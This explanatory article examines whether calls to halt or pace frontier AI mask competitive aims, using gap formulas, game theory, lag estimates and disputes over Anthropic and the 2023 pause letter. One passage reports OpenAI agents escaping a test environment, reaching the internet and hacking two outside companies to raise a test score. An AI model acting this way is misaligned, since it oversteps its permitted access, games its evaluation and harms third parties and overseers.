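# Suspicion that calls to halt AI are strategic moves by rivals

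## What a halt to AI is and what its critics suspect

A halt to artificial intelligence (AI) is a stop to training or running AI systems above a stated level. A government may order one, or developers may agree to one among themselves. People who call for a halt usually give safety as their reason. They fear that AI systems will soon be able to do great harm or escape human control, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Competitors and rival states often suspect that the caller really wants to slow them down. The *pretext charge* is the accusation that a safety reason given for a halt hides a competitive aim. The charge matters because in most emergencies no company or state can halt AI alone, so a halt depends on the consent of the people who distrust it.

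### Frontier models, training and running

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and other data and can then write, reason, code and operate other software. The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work on their successors. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta work at the frontier, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. A *leader* is the company or state with the most capable system, and a *laggard* is one that is behind it. Positions change quickly, and a company behind its domestic rivals may still belong to the leading state.

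Developers train a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its outputs come close to what the developers want. This takes weeks or months, and the longest stage is usually pretraining, in which the model picks up general patterns from a huge body of data. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can then run the model, which means using it to answer questions or carry out tasks.

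A halt to AI can stop the training of more capable models while existing ones stay in use, or it can take existing models out of service, which does not by itself stop new ones from being trained. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted the use of finished models when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all non-US nationals from two new ones, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both from every customer, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

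Training and running have become harder to separate, because current models do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was adding to its own software. A company that stops training but keeps using its best model for research is therefore still preparing the next one. *AI* (Parekh 2026) describes two measures that Anthropic took in November 2026. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which limits training. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, which limits running.

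### Halt, pause and pacing

A *pause* is a halt with a stated end date or end condition. The best-known proposal, from March 2023, was to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Favaro and Clark argue that a credible pause also needs rules on what triggers it, what lifts it, and who judges whether either condition has been met.

*Pacing* means limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without stopping their progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that companies would use the time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added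 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Building a way to pause AI is also different from pausing it. Clark told the BBC that AI companies had an accelerator and no brake, and the June 2026 paper was mainly an argument for building one. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause, and that they expected Anthropic to use it if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. SiliconANGLE presented this conditional offer as a call for the pause itself in the headline of *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

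Such slips affect the pretext charge, because someone who answers a proposal for pacing as if it were a proposal for a halt will overstate how much the caller could gain from it. But a weaker proposal also gives critics a new reason for suspicion, since the caller keeps training models. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, noticed that Amodei had asked nobody to stop, and concluded that the word "frontier" worked "like a moat" around Anthropic's business.

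### Why an emergency halt needs rivals

Some halts don't require other developers to cooperate. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher test score. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. The fault lay in OpenAI's own systems, so the company could stop work on them by itself.

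People demand an emergency halt to AI when they think a grave danger is close. Such a halt usually concerns an ability that several developers are about to reach. Frontier companies worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. If one company stops short of it and another continues, the dangerous system still gets built, and the company that stopped falls behind. Anthropic has said that if it paused alone, the pause would change who the front-runner is and achieve much less than a joint one.

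Axios compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two developers would both rather stop together than race together, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. If the other races, stopping would lose the market without removing the danger, and if the other stops, carrying on can win the lead. Both therefore race. The dilemma weakens if a developer thinks its own next model is likely to ruin it along with everyone else, because winning then has little value. Developers who consider the danger remote have no such reason to hold back.

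*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimated that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, if the American companies paused for six months, they would lose between half and all of their lead over a Chinese developer who kept going.

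So each party wants *verification*, checks by outsiders that the others are keeping their promises. Favaro and Clark concede that this is harder for AI than for missiles. A training run is easier to hide than a silo, the chips and data have many innocent uses, and whoever continues in secret could take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, describes the scheme as an extremely complex form of arms control. Whoever proposes an emergency halt is asking competitors to weaken their position in exchange for promises that nobody can yet check well.

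### Catch-up and lock-in

The pretext charge comes in two opposite forms. The *catch-up charge* is that a halt lets laggards close the gap. This is plausible if the limit is set at the level of the leader's best system, because the leader must then stop while others train systems up to that level. The *lock-in charge* is that a halt protects leaders from challengers, either by freezing the existing order or by bringing in rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. Both charges are made about rivalries between companies and between states.

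| Who suspects whom | Catch-up charge | Lock-in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Company against company | A company that trails wants its rivals to wait for it | A company that leads wants to keep newcomers out |
| State against state | A state that trails wants the other to give up its advantage | A state that leads wants to make its advantage permanent |

Critics do not always settle on one motive. After Anthropic's June 2026 paper, Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE he wondered whether the company wanted a freeze to overtake its rivals or to stay ahead of them. Both can be true at once, since a company may be behind one competitor and ahead of another. Mueller leaned towards the second motive, lock-in, and thought a freeze would help Anthropic keep its strong position in AI for businesses.

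Between companies, the lock-in charge is often one of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulated company shapes the rules to its own advantage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Donald Trump, had accused Anthropic of this before the June 2026 paper appeared, arguing that strict rules would drive out cheaper open-source models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) reproduced, turned the charge into a counter-proposal that the lab with the top-ranked model should stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. The frontier would then stay where it is, and the leader would be the one disadvantaged. Howard does not want a slowdown himself and made the proposal to test those who say they do.

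The two settings also overlap. American labs and officials worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead, as Axios noted, and anyone who shares that worry has reason to ask whether a Chinese appeal for restraint is meant to help China catch up. In China, the analysts at Fudan University saw the American state behind Anthropic's proposal, pointing to the company's work for US defence and intelligence agencies. They warned that a pause resting only on agreement among companies risked becoming "a rhetorical tool in state competition".

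### Gain, sincerity and truth

The charge that a call to halt AI is a pretext conflates three questions: whether its proponent would gain from a halt, whether the proponent believes the warning, and whether the danger is real. Answering one does not settle the others.

Suppose a ferry owner warns a town that its new bridge has a crack. The owner has never looked at the bridge and wants the passengers back, but the crack exists. In the next town, a commuter who needs her town's bridge every day reports a crack in good faith, but it turns out to be a line of old paint. The motive for a warning therefore doesn't settle whether it is true. The ferry's accounts would show who gains, and an engineer could check for the crack, but it would be harder to establish what the ferry owner believed.

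A speaker's motive still affects how much a listener should trust a warning. Suppose the listener puts the chance of a real danger at 10 percent, and a disinterested expert would warn in 90 percent of cases where the danger exists and 10 percent of cases where it does not. If this expert warns, the chance rises to 50 percent, because true alarms (0.1 × 0.9) and false alarms (0.9 × 0.1) are equally likely. If the warning instead comes from someone who profits from alarm and would warn 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger exists, the chance stays at 10 percent. Proof of a selfish motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it is not evidence of safety, so the listener still has to examine the danger itself.

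Critics of Anthropic's June 2026 paper raised different objections, though the press tended to report them as one. Mueller and Sacks mainly discussed what Anthropic stood to gain. Altman, who had earlier called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", attacked its sincerity. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun disputed the danger. Marcus argued that Anthropic's figures described faster programming tools under human supervision, which are a long way from machines that improve themselves. LeCun argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that such machines would need. The strength of these two arguments doesn't depend on whether Anthropic has something to sell. Likewise, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July is evidence about the danger but not about anyone's motives.

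In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology companies' manifestos, grants that Amodei means what he says but objects that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". On this view, good intentions are not a safeguard, because a person can sincerely prefer rules that suit his company. That is a sound reason to have someone else write the rules, but it is not an argument against slowing down, and Karpf agrees that an unchecked commercial race is the worst course.

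### The employees' letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement by employees of competing AI companies, doesn't fit the usual accusations well. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that each company "and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing. It does not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

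The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) passed on an early tally by company in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*: 546 signatories from Anthropic (about 10 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 from Google (about 2 percent). SpaceX's AI arm was conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

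Companies that compete for the same customers cannot all be using one slowdown to overtake each other, so the catch-up charge is much weaker against them. The lock-in charge still applies, because the signatories' employers could gain together at the expense of start-ups, open-source developers and other countries. Huxiu's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, argued that regulation would raise the cost of entry and help the big companies entrench themselves, but also that the signatories really had observed capabilities growing faster than people could check and repair them. One of its examples was an Anthropic model that found weaknesses in two cryptographic algorithms in about 60 hours, for about $100,000.

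Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who thought the statement was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, accused the signatories of toning down their message. Mowshowitz thought the statement was deliberately vague, and that this was right because it allowed people to sign if they agreed on preparing a brake but disagreed about when to use it.

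### Chronology

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, with Elon Musk among the signatories, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures a day later, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
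- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and described the technology's growth as a "warning sign" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei followed with principles for legislation and news of Anthropic's training delay, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

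## Who gains and who loses position when AI development stops

For any one rival, the charge that a halt would let it catch up conflicts with the charge that a halt would lock in the leader's advantage, because after a halt the rival is either closer to the leader or it isn't. Which charge holds depends mainly on what the halt forbids and how fast each party progresses while it lasts.

### The gap after a halt

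Let *G* be the laggard's gap in months, meaning how long ago the leader had the laggard's present capabilities, and let *D* be the length of the halt in months. During the halt the laggard advances at speed *r* and the leader's permitted research advances at speed *s*, both as fractions of the leader's normal speed. If the halt bars only work beyond the leader's current level, then:

gap afterwards = max(0, *G* − *rD*) + *sD*

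The laggard makes up *rD* months but has to stop when it reaches the ceiling. The leader is also barred from training a better model, but it accumulates *sD* months of research that it can use as soon as the halt ends.

If the leader halts for 6 months and learns nothing in that time, a follower that started 6 months behind draws level, and an entrant that started 24 months behind ends 18 months behind. This assumes both work at the leader's normal speed. If the leader's research continues at half speed during the halt, the follower ends 3 months behind.

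| Six-month halt | Follower's gap (months) | Entrant's gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the halt | 6 | 24 |
| Ceiling at the leader's level, *r* = 1, *s* = 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Same ceiling, *r* = 1, *s* = 0.5 | 3 | 21 |
| Same ceiling, *r* = 0.5, *s* = 0.5 | 6 | 24 |
| Same ceiling, *r* = 0.25, *s* = 0.5 | 7.5 | 25.5 |
| Everyone frozen where they stand | 6 | 24 |

Until a laggard reaches the ceiling, a halt narrows its gap with the leader by (*s* − *r*)*D*, where *s* is the laggard's speed, *r* is the speed of the leader's remaining research, and *D* is the length of the halt. The charge that a halt helps laggards catch up therefore holds if *s* is greater than *r*, but the halt widens the lead if *s* is smaller. Lock-in is clearest when everyone has to stop where they stand, because no gap changes and an entrant cannot build a competitive product until the halt ends.

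The formula is rough because it treats capability as a single quantity, although a model can match the leader at coding and trail it on other tasks. It also leaves out what a follower does after reaching the ceiling. In a 12-month halt, the follower in the example would get there after six months and could spend the other six on permitted research.

### Where the limit lies and whom it binds

Which rivals benefit depends on where the limit on AI capability is set. If a government sets it at the level the leader had reached a year earlier, the follower is already above it and must stop along with the leader, while the entrant can keep advancing. A low limit thus protects the leader from its nearest competitor, which could catch up if the limit were set at the leader's current level.

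A limit on computing power, unlike a limit on capability, lets developers keep improving by using compute more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes how developers with less compute compensate in this way. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. Under a compute limit, the most efficient developer might pass the level the leader had reached before the limit.

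Research is hard to stop entirely. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that a halt is supposed to give researchers time to make AI safe, so its rules have to allow safety research. Some of that research will also help to build stronger models, so *s* will rarely be zero. It will be higher for a leader with many chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI computing power at about nine to one, and argues that pacing might slow the United States little or not at all, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. That argument applies to a halt only if the rules let the leader use its chips this way.

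A long halt could also erode the American advantage in chips, because stopping AI training does not stop chip factories. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts being one or two years behind in models while it spends about ten years catching up in chip production. A halt lasting years would therefore help China even if it froze the gap in models.

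If a halt binds only the leader, the follower can overtake it. The gap afterwards is *G* − (*r* − *s*)*D*, which can be negative. A follower 6 months behind that works at full speed through a 12-month halt, while the leader does nothing, finishes 6 months ahead. Carlsmith calls the cautious version "burning a lead": the leader slows down alone and speeds up again before anyone passes it. The size of the lead limits how long the leader can do this, though permitted research can extend the time. If the follower works at full speed (*r* = 1) and the leader at half speed (*s* = 0.5), a 6-month lead lasts a year.

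### Revenue, training costs and the cost of complying

A company can lose part of its technical lead and still profit from a halt in training. For example, a developer might take in $10 billion in six months from its existing models, spend $6 billion on running them and on staff, and spend $5 billion on training the next one, for a loss of $1 billion. If it stopped training, it would make $4 billion. Customers would soon leave for a rival's newer model if it stopped alone, but they would have less reason to leave if all its rivals stopped too. An entrant with no product would have no revenue during the halt and would still have to pay its staff. A halt to running models would instead hurt the leader most, because it has the most revenue to lose.

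The leader's profit also depends on how many followers reach the ceiling, because customers choosing between equally good models will compare prices. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general comparison of text answers and cost 40 percent less. A leader whose followers have caught up saves on training but faces a price war.

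Rules that come with a halt can protect large developers from smaller rivals. Licences, audits and security measures cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one. If they cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, and a start-up with $20 million in revenue spends all of it. The start-up then has less to spend on engineers, so its *r* falls. Critics quoted on American public radio raised a similar concern about the large companies' slowdown plans. They feared that a slowdown would consolidate the frontier labs' power just as many others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*).

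### What three theories predict about the callers

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general mechanism in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a safety rule costs a large firm $1 per unit and its small competitors $5. The small firms produce less, and the market price rises by $3. The large firm then earns $2 more on every unit it still sells. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or lose money first, as a firm does when it undercuts its competitors.

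On this theory, established AI companies will ask for licences and audits, and will want them to last. The leading company will not ask for a cap at its own current level, because that would restrict it before anyone else. Critics who say such a cap is meant to lock in the leader's position need to identify another way it would profit, such as by spending less on training.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle explained how sincere people and self-interested ones come to support the same law. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and gave politicians a respectable argument for it. Bootleggers wanted the ban because closing the legal shops for a day sent them customers. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who fear the technology will make the public case for a halt, while companies that stand to gain will take a close interest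 in the wording of the rules.

Bootleggers gained because they ignored a law that bound their competitors. Their nearest counterpart in an AI halt is a developer who keeps training in secret or in a country outside the rules' reach. A leading developer who obeys the halt resembles them less. Opponents of a halt can have interests too. In 2023 the Center for Data Innovation, a Google-backed group, warned that an American pause would let China gain an advantage, as ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is ‘Dangerous’* records.

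The third theory concerns states. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state judges an agreement by its own gain and by how much more its partner gains. In Grieco's formula, the value of an agreement is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is the partner's, and *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. If a halt brings each side 10 units of safety but the leader loses 6 units' worth of advantage, the leader's net gain is 4 and the laggard's is 10. The agreement is worth 4 − 6*k* to the leader, who refuses it if *k* is above two-thirds, even though the halt would make it better off.

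Two papers from 1991 narrowed this claim. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* attributed the problem to the threat of force, arguing that states turn down lopsided agreements when the partner could use its extra gain to attack them with acceptable losses. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* showed that the worry is strongest between two states and fades quickly as the number of states grows. AI has obvious military uses, and two countries dominate its most advanced development, so neither argument gives much reason to discount the worry in this case.

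These writers' arguments suggest that a trailing state will favour a ceiling at the leader's level, and that the leading state will reject one or insist on terms that preserve its advantage. As in the prisoner's dilemma between companies, the leader has less reason to refuse if it believes the danger is very large. In Carlsmith's illustration, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if a country rushes ahead and builds superintelligent AI first, 60 percent if its rival builds it first, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at *v*, and survival under joint restraint halfway between those two worlds, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 and joint restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Joint restraint is worth more when *v* is above one-ninth, so the leader would prefer a joint halt unless it thought a world led by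 its rival was nearly as bad as extinction.

### How far behind the Chinese and open-weight models are

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so estimates for open-weight models and for Chinese models overlap. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average.

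For open-weight models, Epoch AI used a more detailed method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average gap of 8 points amounts to about seven months of progress. The size of the lag therefore depends on what counts as catching up.

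The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, using a method that estimates each model's ability and each test question's difficulty together. DeepSeek's own test results put it level with American models that were only about two months old. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were not public, so developers could not have tuned their models to those. This makes CAISI's figure more convincing than DeepSeek's.

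*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measured only the ability to carry out cyberattacks. It compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and on the longer attacks, about as well as those released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

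The argument then reopened in July 2026, when Kimi K3 beat the newest American models at designing web pages. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated its lag by comparing it with the American models closest to it on two indexes. It was four to five months behind on Epoch's index but less than two months behind on that of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was well below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

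| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | about 8 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
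| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites 2.7 percent from Stanford University's AI Index, but that figure cannot go into the formula because it does not show how long the difference takes to close. The estimates in months are probably too low, since they cover only models that outsiders can test, and the leading American companies withhold some of their best. The gap may also be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that it could reach nine months, and named American export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes.

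Using CAISI's figure of 8 months for the current gap, a six-month halt at the leader's level would leave the Chinese developer 2 months behind if it kept up full speed and the leader learned nothing. If the leader's research continued at half speed during the halt, the gap would be 5 months. If the Chinese developer also slowed to half speed, the gap would still be 8 months. The result depends at least as much on *r* and *s* as on the current gap, which most of the public argument is about.

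### Whether laggards keep their speed when the leader stops

Before any halt, Chinese developers were keeping pace with the frontier. scaling01 estimates that Moonshot gained 13.8 points a year on Epoch's index and that Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, gained 16.2. The frontier moves at 14 points a year, so their *r* is between 1.0 and 1.2. If the leader is Anthropic, which was gaining 25 points a year, Moonshot's *r* is only 0.55.

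These speeds might not last if the Americans stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from the country's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

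Sources disagree about how much Chinese AI progress depends on American technology. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and by distilling American models on a large scale. It sells such models, so it has an interest in that answer. Beren (2026) replies in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation gives a useful head start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The newsletter mtslive notes in *America First* that two popular American arguments are in tension. If Chinese developers mostly copy American models, slowing the American models alone might slow everyone, and there would be no need to fear that China would pull ahead.

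Distinguishing catching up from overtaking resolves part of the tension. During a halt to training, a laggard can keep learning from the leader's finished models until it nears their level, so distillation keeps *r* high up to that ceiling, beyond which there is no stronger model to copy. Heavy reliance on distillation would therefore support the fear that a halt lets China catch up, but weaken the fear that China would then overtake the US. If Beren is right that most of China's progress is homegrown, the US could lose its lead in a halt that bound only Americans.

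The two charges rest on different assumptions. The catch-up charge assumes that the limit leaves the laggard room to advance, and that the laggard advances faster than the leader's continuing research. The lock-in charge assumes that the limit stops the laggard too, that costs slow the laggard down, or that the leader earns well while standing still. A single halt can meet both sets of conditions for rivals at different distances behind the leader. For example, a six-month halt might set a ceiling at the leader's level while the leader's research continues at half speed. A Chinese developer that starts 8 months behind and works at full speed ends 5 months behind, so the leader can fairly complain that the halt helped a rival catch up. A start-up that starts 24 months behind, and spends so much on licences and audits that it moves at a fifth of the leader's normal speed, ends almost 26 months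 behind and can fairly complain of lock-in.

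## Accusations against AI companies from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 slowdown call

Someone who would gain from a halt may have called for one for other reasons. As evidence of motive, critics have pointed to what the callers owned, what they had said before and what they did next. A caller's conduct helps to show motive only if an insincere caller would have acted differently from a sincere one, and since 2023 both would often have acted the same way.

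### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked developers to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and wanted governments to impose the pause if developers refused. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March. The total later passed 30,000.

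Two of the signatories had competing businesses. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and was now preparing a rival. He incorporated X.AI Corp. in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date. He launched xAI publicly on 12 July, with staff from Google's DeepMind and from Microsoft, as Pastis reported in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (2023). The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to the institute.

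Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters it was "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was trying to slow down the competition, and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Musk's lack of involvement in the drafting does not explain why he signed it.

The letter's terms favoured newcomers. They set the limit at the level of GPT-4, the best model from the leading company, OpenAI, so a company with no model could spend the six months hiring people and buying chips without reaching it. Stability AI released a set of small language models in April 2023, and xAI released its first model, Grok, in November, which the company's own tests showed was weaker than GPT-4. The pause would not have required either company to stop its work. The loss to OpenAI is harder to judge, because Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time.

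Musk built a competitor, as he would have if he had wanted the pause only to gain time for one, but sincere people have also started AI companies. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both said they did so because they feared what others would do with the technology. Musk had also been warning about AI long before he founded xAI. Pastis quotes a 2014 speech in which Musk compared AI to summoning a demon.

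In June 2023 Musk said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause," and that he had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). If he already believed this in March, the letter was a poor way to gain time on OpenAI, since the plan needed OpenAI to stop. It would also mean that he signed without expecting to have to pause himself. However, he made the remark after the call had failed, when he risked nothing by saying it. It would have been more telling if he had promised in March that his own company would not start work until the six months were over. He made no such promise, though the letter did not require one.

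Most signatories had no AI company to advance. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Bengio then turned his research towards safety and in 2025 founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it. He would have had no reason to do that if he had signed only to help Musk. Even if the worst account of Musk is right, his interests are therefore weak evidence of why the others signed.

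Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face whose work the letter cited, suspected a different kind of gain. She told Reuters that the letter set out priorities and a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the institute. On this view, they would gain attention for remote dangers at the expense of present ones such as biased systems. Mitchell also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, which would have made compliance impossible to check.

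Opponents of the pause also had commercial interests. Aidan Gomez, who called it "not plausibly implementable", ran Cohere, a start-up then worth $2 billion. No major developer paused, so the signatories with companies never had to show whether they would have kept to the pause's terms.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

The lock-in charge became a public dispute in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that developers were growing very powerful systems they did not fully understand. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

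Anthropic had sought regulation. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it was the only major AI developer to back SB 53, a Californian law that makes leading developers disclose more about safety, and that it had opposed a federal bill to block state AI laws for ten years. These facts are consistent with both Sacks's account and the company's own.

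Most of the people who took sides had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that had invested in it. Musk, who endorsed Sacks, owned a competitor. Albergotti (2025) had less to gain. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he judged from years of reporting on companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and saw a real disagreement about the technology. A reporter's impression is modest evidence, but it is better than an endorsement from an investor or a rival.

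The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might be "the only private company in the world at some point". The company's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the remark himself. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) covers the exchange. Baker's story carries little weight because he did not name his sources.

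Sacks also repeated his charge of regulatory capture, which did not depend on what Amodei had said in private. The regulatory adviser Eric Miller had made the same argument in July in *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. Miller gave the example of a ten-person start-up that could not cope with complicated rules.

Amodei answered Baker in a post on X, where he wrote that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He said SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, and wanted the government to test frontier models more strictly than weaker ones. As for the July letter on pacing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would limit only the very best models, and that this "hurts the business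 interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

Kahn reports that Anthropic's sales were then running at $65 billion a year, 130 times the SB 53 threshold, so the company bears the burden it asked for. Amodei described the exemption as slightly more complete than it is. SB 53 places some lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents, on any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whatever its revenue, though few small companies can afford training on that scale.

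Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that a revenue threshold frees them from the cost of the rules. They have some reason to, since a growing company has to prepare before it reaches the threshold, and a large customer may demand the same paperwork from its small suppliers. Frazier concludes that lawmakers should look at what companies experience as well as the wording of a bill. The exemption also does not answer an argument in Miller's article. Many start-ups build on open-weight models made by someone else, so if a government could block the release of a powerful open model, they would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic, even though the rule did not apply to them.

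Salop and Scheffman's theory predicts that a company trying to use safety rules against start-ups would lobby for fixed costs that fall on every company, but Anthropic argued for exempting more companies. This is limited evidence against the simplest form of the lock-in charge, because Anthropic has more to fear from OpenAI and Google than from the exempt start-ups, and those two would have to adopt testing and disclosure that Anthropic already practises. Anthropic may have asked for such rules because it thinks they work or because it has already paid for them, and its lobbying record does not show which.

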